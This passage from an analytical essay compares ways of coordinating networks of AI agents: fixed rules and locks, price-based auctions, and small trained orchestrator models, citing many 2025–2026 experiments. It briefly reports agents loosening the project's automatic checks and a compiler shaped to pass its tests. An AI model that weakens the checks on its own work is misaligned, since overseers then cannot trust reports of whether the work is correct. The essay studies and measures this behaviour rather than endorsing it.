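The locks worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. They stopped working when the agents had to build the kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

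Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established open-source C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, and the program could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. The kernel has 2,844 C files in one standard configuration, so repeated halving could isolate a single bad file in about 12 builds. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs.

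This change left the agents and the locking rule as they were. The agents could divide the work again because Carlini had worked out how to break one large pass-or-fail test into thousands of small ones. He writes that "most of my effort went into designing the environment around Claude", including the tests, and says that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he built an automatic check that blocked such changes. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who made the same point more critically, listing the redesigned tests and workarounds that a human engineer had to provide.

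Outside reviewers found that the compiler matched its tests closely. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was impressed and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he saw design choices aimed at passing tests and doubted that the compiler would generalise well beyond them. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026), an independent test, reports that it compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but that the build failed at linking, which joins the compiled files into one program. In the same test, the database SQLite gave correct answers when built with the compiler, but took over two hours to finish a set of queries that took 10 seconds with unoptimised GCC. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with serious measurements, found that programs lost more than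 70% of their performance on average across eight standard workloads.

Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiler's output efficient, so the slowness was not simply an oversight. The tests that work had to pass to be accepted mainly measured correctness, and that is mostly what the network achieved.

The experiment is evidence against the need for a separate intelligent orchestrator, since a loop and a folder of text files were enough to coordinate the project. But it doesn't show that a network can work without intelligent coordination, because every worker was a frontier model that chose its own tasks and resolved its own merge conflicts. How much the workers benefited from existing compilers in their training data is a separate question.

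Managers can also run a project of this kind. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), a root agent and several layers of managers divided the specification of a C compiler among more than 1,000 short-lived agents over 123 hours. Their compiler handled 93 of 100 randomly generated test programs, and the other seven timed out under both it and the reference compiler. The two projects used different tests, so their results do not establish which arrangement is better.

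### Traces, locks and records

Insects such as termites coordinate by leaving traces that guide the next insect, a process called stigmergy. Software agents can do the same with files, task lists and comments, and in 2026 several groups tested how well this works.

The choice of rule matters even when the agents have no intelligence. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, simulated 32 scripted agents picking tasks from a common pool. With no coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated work another agent had already finished. Locks cut this only to 64%, because a lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time but doesn't stop one from doing it again later. When the agents also consulted a shared record of finished tasks, duplication fell to zero and useful output was more than three times as high as with no coordination. Carlini's agents had something like this record in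 the code's history and the progress notes he told them to keep. Scripts always follow their instructions, but language models may not. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave up on locks when it tried to coordinate large groups of agents with them.

Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, studied about 30 agents that maintained a commercial security tool. Each agent woke on a schedule, read the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, did one limited task and stopped. Some looked for bugs, some fixed them and some reviewed the fixes. No agent directed the others. Over 15 days the project recorded 704 new issues, 95% of them filed by agents, and the network closed 450 as fixed. The number of changes accepted each day rose from about 2 to about 35. Jiang and Lysenko warn that the agents arrived gradually and their instructions kept changing, so the rise may have other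 causes too.

Jiang and Lysenko limit their claim to work that fits in a single proposed change and can wait an hour, and they accept that tightly connected work may need planners. People also approved 534 of the 541 accepted changes, though one reviewer approved 502 without asking for any alterations. The setup prompt that Jiang and Lysenko distilled from this network includes a manager agent that assigns tasks and adjusts schedules, which suggests that they expect some orchestration to be useful, even if it happens through the same noticeboard.

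### When rules are enough

Fixed rules can coordinate a network when somebody already knows how to divide the work, the results can be checked easily and reliably, and the parts can be finished separately. The Hanoi experiment met all three conditions from the start. The compiler project stopped meeting the third when it reached the kernel, and met it again only because GCC existed.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show how much separability matters. They wrote pairs of programming requests that two developers might independently make for the same code. In the hardest pairs, each request called for changes that broke the other, although one careful design could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each with one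 request, did so 16% of the time, and a shared file for messages raised this only to between 20% and 22%. Sometimes the agents agreed on a sound design and still failed, because they chose different variable names or because each left the merging to the other.

Good checks on the individual parts are not enough when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. When each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request, joint success reached 38%, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests.

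A different fixed rule, making the agents take turns, did help. When the second agent started only after the first had finished, and so worked on code that already contained the first agent's changes, joint success rose from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. It also rose with six other combinations of model and software wrapper, from 19% to 60% on average. Taking turns requires no intelligence from the coordinator, and it recovered most of the success lost when the agents worked in parallel. But it takes longer, since a hundred agents would have to wait in a queue.

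### Signs that rules are failing

Output can rise even as a rule-based network fails, so an evaluator needs more specific signs than total output. Repeated and overwritten work is the easiest to count. If adding agents increases activity but not the number of distinct finished tasks, as happened with the kernel, the work can no longer be divided into independent parts.

Finished parts can also fail when combined. In 58% of the parallel failures on conflicting requests that Mediratta and colleagues examined, two changes each passed their own tests but did not work in any combination. In a voting system, a vote that is slow to settle can be a similar sign of trouble. Most moves in the Hanoi run needed three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. The right answer won, but a designer could respond to such a step by trying a different prompt or a more capable model.

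Checks can also become less useful while their results still look good. By day 17, at least 25 of the 450 fixes in Jiang and Lysenko's network had turned out to be wrong, and bug-hunting agents had exposed most of these by finding new faults. Nobody had reopened the original issues, so a count of reopened issues would have shown no errors. Agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automatic checks, and seven of those loosened the checks. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence of deliberate gaming, but they recommend measuring progress with tests that the agents cannot edit.

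How often a person has to step in bears most directly on the objection. Carlini redesigned the tests whenever the agents got stuck, and the maintainer of Jiang and Lysenko's network changed its agents' instructions 16 times during the study. Anyone who describes such a network as running without an intelligent coordinator should count those interventions, because each one is a coordination decision that the rules could not make.

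## Coordinating by prices and bids

Unlike a fixed rule, a price can adapt to unforeseen situations because it moves as people trade. This is the attraction of Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that agents could buy the skills they lack. If every agent bids for the work it does well and leaves the rest, tasks might reach suitable workers even though no component understands all of them.

### Knowledge that no planner holds

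The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for coordinating by prices in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Some economists of the 1930s had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that nobody could give the board that information. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, and it is scattered among the people on the spot.

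Prices let others act on such knowledge without acquiring it. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. Users everywhere economise on tin without needing to know which happened.

Hayek's argument applies to agents only if they know things that a coordinator does not. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, consider the objection that there are only a few frontier models and an operator can observe them. They answer that an agent also includes its tools, memory and software environment, which a coordinator cannot see when somebody else runs the agent. A company that runs 50 copies of one model with the same tools has very little dispersed knowledge to draw on, so the argument gives it little reason to set up a market.

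### The Contract Net Protocol

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid G. Smith published a procedure for sharing work among networked computers without a permanent controller. Any computer with a task to pass on becomes that task's manager. Smith's example was a network of sensors that tracked vehicles.

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include and a deadline.
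2. The other computers compare the announcements they have received and bid on tasks that suit them. In the sensor network, a bid gives the computer's position and lists its sensors.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result. It can also divide the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

A bid can be a description of the bidder's abilities instead of a price. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the scheme to language models. Each agent estimates how well it could do the task, and the manager announces the task again if the winner fails. The guide warns that language models often overestimate themselves, and recommends that bids also reflect past success on similar tasks.

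The protocol has no permanent orchestrator, but a manager still has to write the announcement, decide what a bid must include and judge the report. This is easy for sensors, because their position and equipment determine which ones are suitable. But to announce "analyse this company", the manager would need to know enough about financial analysis to ask bidders the right questions.

### Traders with zero intelligence

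In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much intelligence traders need for a market to work. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and programs that named prices at random in others. Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence traders.

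Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. The random traders came close to 100% once a rule barred buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the market's structure, regardless of how intelligent the traders were.

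For example, suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 2, 5 and 9. Each trade produces a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. A planner who knew all six numbers would have the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 5, for a total gain of 18 − 7 = 11.

Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. The buyer bids a random amount between zero and her value, the seller asks a random amount between his cost and 12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Meetings continue until no remaining pair could trade without a loss. This market is simpler than Gode and Sunder's auction and allows an exact calculation.

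| Trades (buyer's value with seller's cost) | Total gain | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with 2 and 8 with 5, or 10 with 5 and 8 with 2 | 11 | 85% |
| 10 with 9 and 8 with 2, or 10 with 5 and 4 with 2 | 7 | 11% |
| 10 with 9, 8 with 5 and 4 with 2 | 6 | 4% |

The average gain is about 10.3, or 94% of the maximum. Buyers with high values tend to bid high and sellers with low costs tend to ask for less, so the pairs with the most to gain are the most likely to trade. If every bid and ask were a random number between 0 and 12, with no rule against losses, all six people would eventually trade. The total gain would be 22 − 16 = 6 however they paired up, or 55% of the maximum.

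*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium. At the equilibrium price, buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer, and economists expect competition to push the price towards that level. Suppose the example had five sellers instead of three, each with a cost of 2. Two of them would be left without a customer, so sellers who wanted to make a sale would undercut one another until the price fell to about 2. Random sellers would go on asking anything from 2 to 12. All three buyers would still get an item that cost 2 to supply, so the market would be perfectly efficient, but nearly every trade would take place above the equilibrium price.

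Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders simple machine learning, which made them behave much more like people. They presented this as showing that a market requires slightly more intelligence than previously claimed. The error still matters for Hayek's argument, which relies on prices to carry information. If the price stays high for work that already has too many workers, developers will build still more workers for it.

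*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* presents a replication in which the original efficiency figures depended crucially on a subtle assumption about the trading protocol. Somebody had to choose that protocol, just as somebody had to choose the tests for Carlini's compiler. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, argues that some market outcomes are sensitive to the traders' intelligence and others are not.

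Gode and Sunder's traders knew exactly what the item was worth to them or what it cost, and the rule against losses depends on that knowledge. But an agent bidding on a programming job doesn't know how much computation it will use or whether it will succeed.

### Paying the previous worker

Trading a single item requires no plan. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum tested whether payments could also coordinate a long sequence of steps. In his program, the Hayek machine, simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the previous winner, changed the state of the problem, and collected the next winner's bid. The rule that finished the problem received the reward.

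Suppose a solved puzzle pays 100. A rule that can finish the puzzle from a certain position might bid 90 for its turn. The rule that produced this position receives the 90, so it can bid almost that much for its own turn, and so on back to the first move. Each rule needs to recognise only the positions where it is useful. Rules that lose money disappear, and new ones take their place.

Baum's main test was Blocks World, in which the program copies a target stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that rules that began as random code learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while a rival method managed eight at most on a comparable problem. Their economy did less well on Rubik's cube, which was harder, and could unscramble only about half of it. These are striking results for a system without a planner,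 but the experimenters chose the puzzles and could tell exactly when the rules had solved one.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system with language-model agents. Each agent has one prompt that determines when it bids and another that determines what it does if it wins. Its bid is fixed when it joins, slightly above its rivals' bids, so every newcomer gets at least one trial. Agents pay a regular rent. A language model writes variations on the prompts of the richest agents and amends the prompts of bankrupt ones.

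In a test on questions about company filings, each agent had one of four tools. The economy averaged 52.5% correct, against 45.0% for a single agent with all four. Without the auction, the average fell only to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when Qi and colleagues stopped copying the successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped replacing the bankrupt ones with amended versions. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the prompts, a job for a model that can understand why an agent failed. On a set of mathematics problems, the economy averaged 43.9%, worse than the 51.9% scored by a single agent without restrictions. The 57.0% that Qi and colleagues highlight was their best run.

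Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all the tools to the company-filings market. It multiplied at first, then shrank back to one agent, while two kinds of single-tool agent grew to five to eight agents each. This is some evidence that the most general agent doesn't automatically gain control of a market. However, all the agents ran on the same language model, so the specialists were narrow only in their tools and instructions.

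### Agents that misjudge themselves

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to bid. They asked six models to estimate their chance of success and their token use before each of 93 programming tasks. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average estimated chance of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Only two of the six predicted their successes better than a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

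Errors of this size can send work to the wrong agent. Suppose that an agent receives its bid b only if it succeeds, pays a penalty L if it fails, and spends c on computation either way. If its chance of success is p, it breaks even when pb = c + L(1 − p), so the lowest bid it can afford is

b = (c + L(1 − p)) / p

Suppose a task costs an agent 10 cents to attempt, and the agent is paid its bid if it succeeds and fined $2 if it fails. An agent that correctly estimates its chance of success at 80% must bid at least 63 cents to break even. A rival with a 60% chance should bid at least $1.50, but if it believes its chance is 90%, it will bid 33 cents and win. It then loses an average of 70 cents per task. If the market lasted long enough, the rival would go bankrupt, as in Baum's system, but until then the customer gets the less reliable agent.

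Fradkin and Krishnan saw something similar when they let the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. Gemini bid aggressively and won more tasks, but did them badly. The market solved 23 tasks, against 27 when a single call to GPT-5.2-pro assigned the workers. When each bidder got a summary of its own past success and overconfidence, the market solved 28. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the same market had solved 29 tasks in an earlier run. GPT-5.2 working alone solved 37 in a better software environment, so the workers' tools mattered much more than who assigned the tasks.

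One remedy is to judge bidders on something other than their confidence. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, assign each reasoning step according to calibrated competence, and report that this matched or beat single models and other routing methods on five benchmarks. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, ask each agent for a short plan. The agents assess one another's plans, and a formula weighs each plan's predicted value against its cost. In tests with four sizes of one model on 753 search and programming tasks, the auction reduced the largest agent's workload by 52%, cut costs by 35% and slightly raised accuracy, compared with giving that agent every task.

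An agent that can assess a rival's plan for any task already has some of the breadth that the auction was meant to make unnecessary. The auction also still needed capable workers. The smallest agent scored about 90% as well as the largest on tasks that take a person a few seconds, but on the longest tasks, which take up to an hour, it scored only 25% as well on search and 17% as well on programming.

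Buyers make mistakes too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The paper compares the outcome with the best one an all-knowing planner could arrange, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their needs. The best models of the time came close to this only when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses, and did worse when they had to search for themselves.

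When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. A business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by charging less, so prices there carry little of the information that Hayek's argument depends on. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but the experiment shows that a market needs competent buyers as well as competent workers.

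### Markets against central coordinators

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between bidding and central control. It keeps Baum's rule that each winner pays the previous one, but gives every agent a small neural network that learns from past profits how much to bid. The language models do not change.

In one experiment, agents answered questions using four separate document collections: Wikipedia, medical journals, social media and news. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent wrote the answer. The centralized alternative was a single agent that chose each step itself. In a second experiment, ten agents each saw one of ten paragraphs, and the answer depended on two of those paragraphs. The central agent could see the titles of all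 ten paragraphs.

The third experiment used olympiad mathematics problems. Some agents bid to propose a solution, others to check it and others to improve it, while a submitter bid to hand in the current answer. Work stopped when the submitter won the bidding. The centralized alternative was a language model instructed to manage the same process.

The Strange Loop Canon essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*, by one of the makers of MarketBench, reports a much smaller test with 15 tasks in programming, reasoning and synthesis. The central coordinator was a frontier model that split each task among three workers, criticised the result and revised it.

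| Test | Market | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Four document collections (Gemp and colleagues) | 73.4% | 48.4% with the same model, 78.8% with a stronger one |
| Ten paragraphs (Gemp and colleagues) | 85.0% | 84.8% with the same model, 91.2% with a stronger one |
| Olympiad mathematics (Gemp and colleagues) | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| 50 programming tasks (Fradkin and Krishnan) | 29 and 23 solved in two runs | 27 solved |
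| 15 mixed tasks (Strange Loop Canon) | 7.2 out of 10, for $1.34 | 6.7 out of 10, for $5.33 |

Markets performed about as well as coordinators of similar ability, but did worse than a stronger model wherever Gemp and colleagues tested one. The market was much cheaper, though, costing about a tenth of a cent per question on the document collections, compared with just over one cent for the stronger model.

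Training, rather than prices, may explain some or all of the large gap in the first row, because the market's bidding networks had learned from earlier questions while the central agent had only its instructions. When Gemp and colleagues used a different learning method for the bids, the market scored 40.0%, below the central agent. In the 15-task test, the market's advantage came mostly from reasoning problems, where a second model could try again after the first failed, which a central coordinator could also arrange.

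Gemp and colleagues' tests with language models also have a central component. A language model called the assessor reads the current state of the work and scores the agents or their candidate solutions, and the bidding networks use its output. On the ten-paragraph questions, the market cost eight times as much as the central agent on the same model, and the assessor accounted for about 94% of the market's cost. Choosing workers from such scores is close to what a trained router does.

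Markets also need competition. Gemp and colleagues showed why with simulated translators. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. When only one agent could take the next step, it bid almost nothing. The agent before it then earned too little to cover its costs and dropped out, which left other agents without rivals, until the whole market failed. With four competitors for each step, every bidding method they tried found a profitable level. A network in which only one agent has each skill is therefore poorly suited to this kind of market.

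### The six jobs in a market

Prices work well for *routing*, which these systems were designed to do. The mathematics auction shows that prices can also be used to *decide whether to stop*, since work ends when no agent expects another step to be worth its cost. Zhang's survey had found no system that explicitly trained this decision.

Prices help much less with *splitting* a task. Gemp and colleagues decided in advance that mathematics needs proposers, checkers and improvers, and Qi and colleagues started most of their markets with similar roles. In the Contract Net Protocol, a contractor can divide its own task, but it must know how. *Briefing* is easier when agents work in sequence, because each buyer receives all the work so far. However, the agents then can't work in parallel, which Gemp and colleagues list as a limitation.

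*Combining* still requires an agent that can do it, such as the sales agent that writes the final answer. *Checking* is the most serious gap, because every payment in Baum's chain depends on the reward at the end. These experiments used puzzles with a definite solution, programs with tests and questions with known answers. Company reports have no such test, so if a customer pays for reports that look convincing, the market will reward agents for writing them, whether or not the reports are right.

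Markets therefore spread some of the competence an orchestrator would need among their participants. Each worker has to know the limits of its own ability, which takes much less breadth than knowing everyone's, and a small network trained on past results can supply part of that knowledge. But someone still has to be able to describe each task and recognise a good result, and for general work those customers and judges would together have to cover every field.

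None of the language-model markets refutes the claim that an orchestrator must be generally intelligent, because each covered one kind of task at a time and their narrow roles mostly ran on general-purpose models. A stronger test would use several competing models for each speciality, each weak outside its field, and replace the assessor with records of past performance.

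## Coordinating with a small trained model

A model can learn from past results which worker suits which task, so choosing a worker doesn't require a market. Since 2025 several groups have trained small language models to coordinate much more capable ones, and these networks have outscored every model in them on a range of benchmarks. Whether that weakens the objection depends on what the small model contributes.

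### What routing alone can add

The simplest thing an orchestrator can contribute is a good choice of worker. Suppose three workers attempt the same 100 tasks. Worker A solves 60, worker B 50 and worker C 40, and 78 of the tasks are solved by at least one of them. A network that gives every task to A scores 60, while one that picks a worker able to do the task, whenever there is one, scores 78. This is the perfect-routing score, and no choice of worker can beat it because none of the three can solve the other 22 tasks.

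If the network scores 83, at least five of its successes came from splitting, briefing, checking or combining. One worker might have written a plan that let another finish a task neither could do alone, or a checker might have sent a wrong answer back for a second attempt. A score below 78 proves much less, because a network may brief its workers very well and still send many tasks to the wrong ones.

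The possible gain from routing depends on how much the workers' abilities overlap. If B and C solved only tasks that A also solved, the perfect-routing score would be 60 and a router would be useless. If the three failed independently, all would fail on 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of tasks, and perfect routing would score 88.

Luck can inflate the figure. Suppose the three workers are copies of one model that solves each task half the time. If each copy makes one attempt, at least one of them will succeed on about 88 of 100 tasks (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%). But no router can tell in advance which copy will succeed, so a network that picks one copy per task will solve about 50 on average. It could reach 88 only by checking the finished answers. A careful evaluator therefore runs every worker several times on each task and compares average success rates.

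### TRINITY

In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to coordinate seven larger models. These included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were frontier models in mid-2025.

The small model reads the question and all the work so far, and the program takes its hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that encode what it has read. The program does not use the small model's own text. A single layer of weights converts the 1,024 numbers into ten scores, seven for choosing a worker and three for choosing a role. The layer has 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 weights. Training also adjusts 9,216 scaling factors inside the small model, which makes 19,456 trained parameters in all.

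A larger model in the thinker role plans the solution or criticises what exists. In the role Xu and colleagues call "worker", it carries out a step. In the verifier role, it accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The network stops when a verifier accepts or after five turns. The coordinator does the routing and decides when to ask for a plan or a check, but the larger models do the planning and checking, following role instructions that Xu and colleagues wrote.

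The training method imitates evolution. In each generation, a program makes about 32 randomly altered copies of the parameters, tries each copy in 16 runs, and averages the most successful copies to form the parent of the next generation. The program also learns how much to vary each parameter. Its only feedback is whether the final answer was right. After training with a standard reinforcement learning method on the same budget, the coordinator chose workers almost at random, and the network solved 25% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 61% after evolutionary training.

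On four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming, TRINITY averaged 70.4%. None of its workers scored as high alone, even with five times the usual output limit or five rounds to revise their own answers. TRINITY also came close to the perfect-routing score on three of the four benchmarks. With no output limits on LiveCodeBench, it solved 86.2% of the problems, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone.

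Good routing could explain most of this, though the roles also mattered, since the average fell to 67.0% without them. When Xu and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the workers and roles without training it for the task, the average dropped to 53.8%. Gemini had far more knowledge relevant to the questions than the 0.6-billion-parameter model did, but it had no data on how the seven workers performed on them.

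The coordinator's hidden states suggest why such a small model was enough. Using only these states, a simple classifier always correctly identified which of the four benchmarks a question came from. Telling a programming problem from a general-knowledge question is an easy case of routing.

### The Conductor

Some of the same researchers also trained an orchestrator that does more than route. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor from a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, it writes a plan of up to five steps as three lists, which specify the worker for each step, the worker's instructions, and the earlier results the worker can see.

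One question was how much more Pam paid for discounted theatre tickets than Susan did. The Conductor assigned one worker to calculate Susan's bill and another to calculate Pam's, with neither seeing the other's work, and a third to read both results and find the difference. For programming problems, it often had one worker design a method and another write the code.

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems from the same four areas. In each of 200 rounds, it wrote 64 plans for each of four questions, and the workers carried them out. A plan scored 0 if the program couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. The training then made plans that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely.

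The Conductor averaged 77.27% over seven benchmarks, three of which it had not trained on. Its best worker, GPT-5, averaged 74.78%. The comparison doesn't show how the systems perform on equal resources, because it used each model's best recorded score at full reasoning effort and the Conductor called an average of three workers per question.

In a controlled comparison on the four training benchmarks, Nielsen and colleagues limited every worker to 4,096 tokens of output and the least reasoning it allowed. The Conductor scored 72.35%. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.60% with an output limit five times as large. Earlier coordination methods using the same seven workers scored lower than that. RouterDC, which learns to pick one worker per question, scored 52.41%, well below the 64.14% that Gemini scored alone under the 4,096-token limit, so a poorly trained router can do worse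 than no router.

Nielsen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed.

- **Different workers.** On three benchmarks outside the training set, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. When GPT-5 did every step of the Conductor's plans, the average was 69.8%, and with the full set of workers it was 72.9%. So nearly three-quarters of the gain required a mixture of models.
- **Written instructions.** Nielsen and colleagues trained another version that chose the workers and what they saw, but sent each of them the same request to solve the question. It averaged 70.5% on the four training benchmarks, 1.9 points below the full Conductor and almost exactly TRINITY's score with the same workers. Most of the loss came from LiveCodeBench, where it fell from 64.3% to 58.6%.
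- **Worked examples.** The Conductor's prompt contains four examples of successful plans. Without them, a Conductor trained in the same way averaged 67.8%. The researchers had picked the examples from earlier training runs, so part of the coordinating skill came from their selection.

The researchers also put frontier models in the Conductor's place, without training them for the role. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.6% over four benchmarks and GPT-5 averaged 70.0% when directing the three strongest workers, compared with 75.6% for the Conductor. Most of the gap between Gemini and the Conductor came from LiveCodeBench, where the Conductor scored 83.9% and Gemini 70.3%. The two were level on a test of graduate-level science.

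This comparison may have been unfair to the frontier models. Nielsen and colleagues identified the workers to the Conductor only by number, so that it would not rely on familiar names, and they report using the same prompts for the frontier models that replaced it. If the frontier models also saw only numbers, they had little basis for choosing among the workers, while the Conductor had learned from thousands of trials what each one could do. The result shows the value of experience with particular workers, but it is much weaker evidence about how intelligent an orchestrator must be.

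### Two sizes of Conductor

Nielsen and colleagues trained a second, smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, in the same way and compared the two on LiveCodeBench. By the end of training, both chose the same three frontier models in the same proportions. The smaller Conductor beat all the earlier methods, but the larger one did better, an advantage they attribute to the instructions the larger one wrote.

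In one example, a mathematics question asked for only the final result, without explanation. The smaller Conductor passed this restriction on to the first worker, so the second worker, which was supposed to check the first one's reasoning, had little to check.

This suggests that routing needs little capability once a model has had enough practice with its workers, while briefing keeps improving as the orchestrator becomes more capable. The evidence is thin because it comes from two sizes of one model on a single benchmark, and the explanation is based only on reading the plans. Nobody tested that explanation directly by giving the smaller model's workers the larger model's instructions. Splitting and briefing are also hard to separate here, since an instruction to design an algorithm does both.

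The example also does not show that the larger model's advantage was breadth. The smaller Conductor wrongly applied a rule about the final answer to the working, a mistake unrelated to mathematical knowledge. Understanding a step's purpose may matter more for briefing than knowing many subjects, at least for questions as self-contained as these.

An orchestrator can also delegate the planning. Nielsen and colleagues found that the Conductor sometimes asked a stronger worker, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide on the subtasks and direct the other models, which they call "task abdication". TRINITY's thinker role does something similar by design. In both cases the apparent orchestrator is small, but a frontier model does some of the orchestrating, so a small orchestrator that relies on such a planner doesn't refute the claim that a general network needs a general orchestrator.

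### ToolOrchestra

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter model ordinary agent tools, such as web search and a code interpreter. They also let it call other models as tools, including GPT-5, cheaper general models, and specialists in mathematics and programming. Unlike the Conductor, it decided one step at a time, for up to 50 turns, so it could respond to each result. They trained it by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, cheaply and quickly while following users' preferences about which tools to use.

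The researchers tested the small trained model as orchestrator on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, and tested several models without that training in the same role.

| Model in charge | Score with basic tools only | Score when it can also call other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 34.6% |
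| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after ToolOrchestra training | not reported | 37.1% |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model could answer almost none of these questions itself, but scored 30.6% once it could call stronger models. Su and colleagues found that it relied heavily on GPT-5, so it behaved rather like a program that forwards requests. GPT-5 was the most capable model in the test, but it was not good at deciding when to delegate. It did much worse with helpers than without them because it passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

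Training raised the small model's score by 6.5 points and cut the average cost per question, across this exam and a second benchmark, from 27.6 cents to 9.2. GPT-5 with basic tools cost 30.2 cents. The lower cost is a firmer result than the two-point lead over GPT-5, because differences in set-up can change scores by more than two points. On a third benchmark, τ²-Bench, for example, Su and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 77.7%, while OpenAI had reported 84.2%. Their orchestrator scored 80.2%, between the two.

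These results count against the idea that a network gets its abilities from its orchestrator, since the orchestrator could do little on its own. They are weaker evidence for a patchwork, because GPT-5 with just a search engine and a code interpreter was nearly as capable as the network.

### Fugu

In June 2026 Sakana AI released Fugu, a commercial product based on TRINITY and the Conductor. When a trial version opened in April, the company's *Sakana Fugu* described the orchestrator as "a small language model itself". Fugu looked like a single model to the user, but behind it were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

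Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Fugu. The standard version works like TRINITY without the roles. It picks one worker at each turn and passes on the request, which keeps delays short. Fugu Ultra writes plans for several workers, as the Conductor does, and takes longer.

Sakana AI trained the standard version in two stages. First, it ran every worker several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers and averaged the results, which guards against mistaking luck for skill. The orchestrator then learned to match a distribution that favours the better workers without ignoring the rest. If worker j has average success r(j), its share is

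p(j) = exp(r(j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(r(k)/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the best worker dominates. With success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% and a temperature of 0.3, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. In the second stage, Sakana AI used evolution to train the orchestrator on whole programming sessions, with repeated edits, tool calls and error messages. Some workers that reasoned well turned out to be less reliable at using tools and editing files, which a test of single questions would not have revealed.

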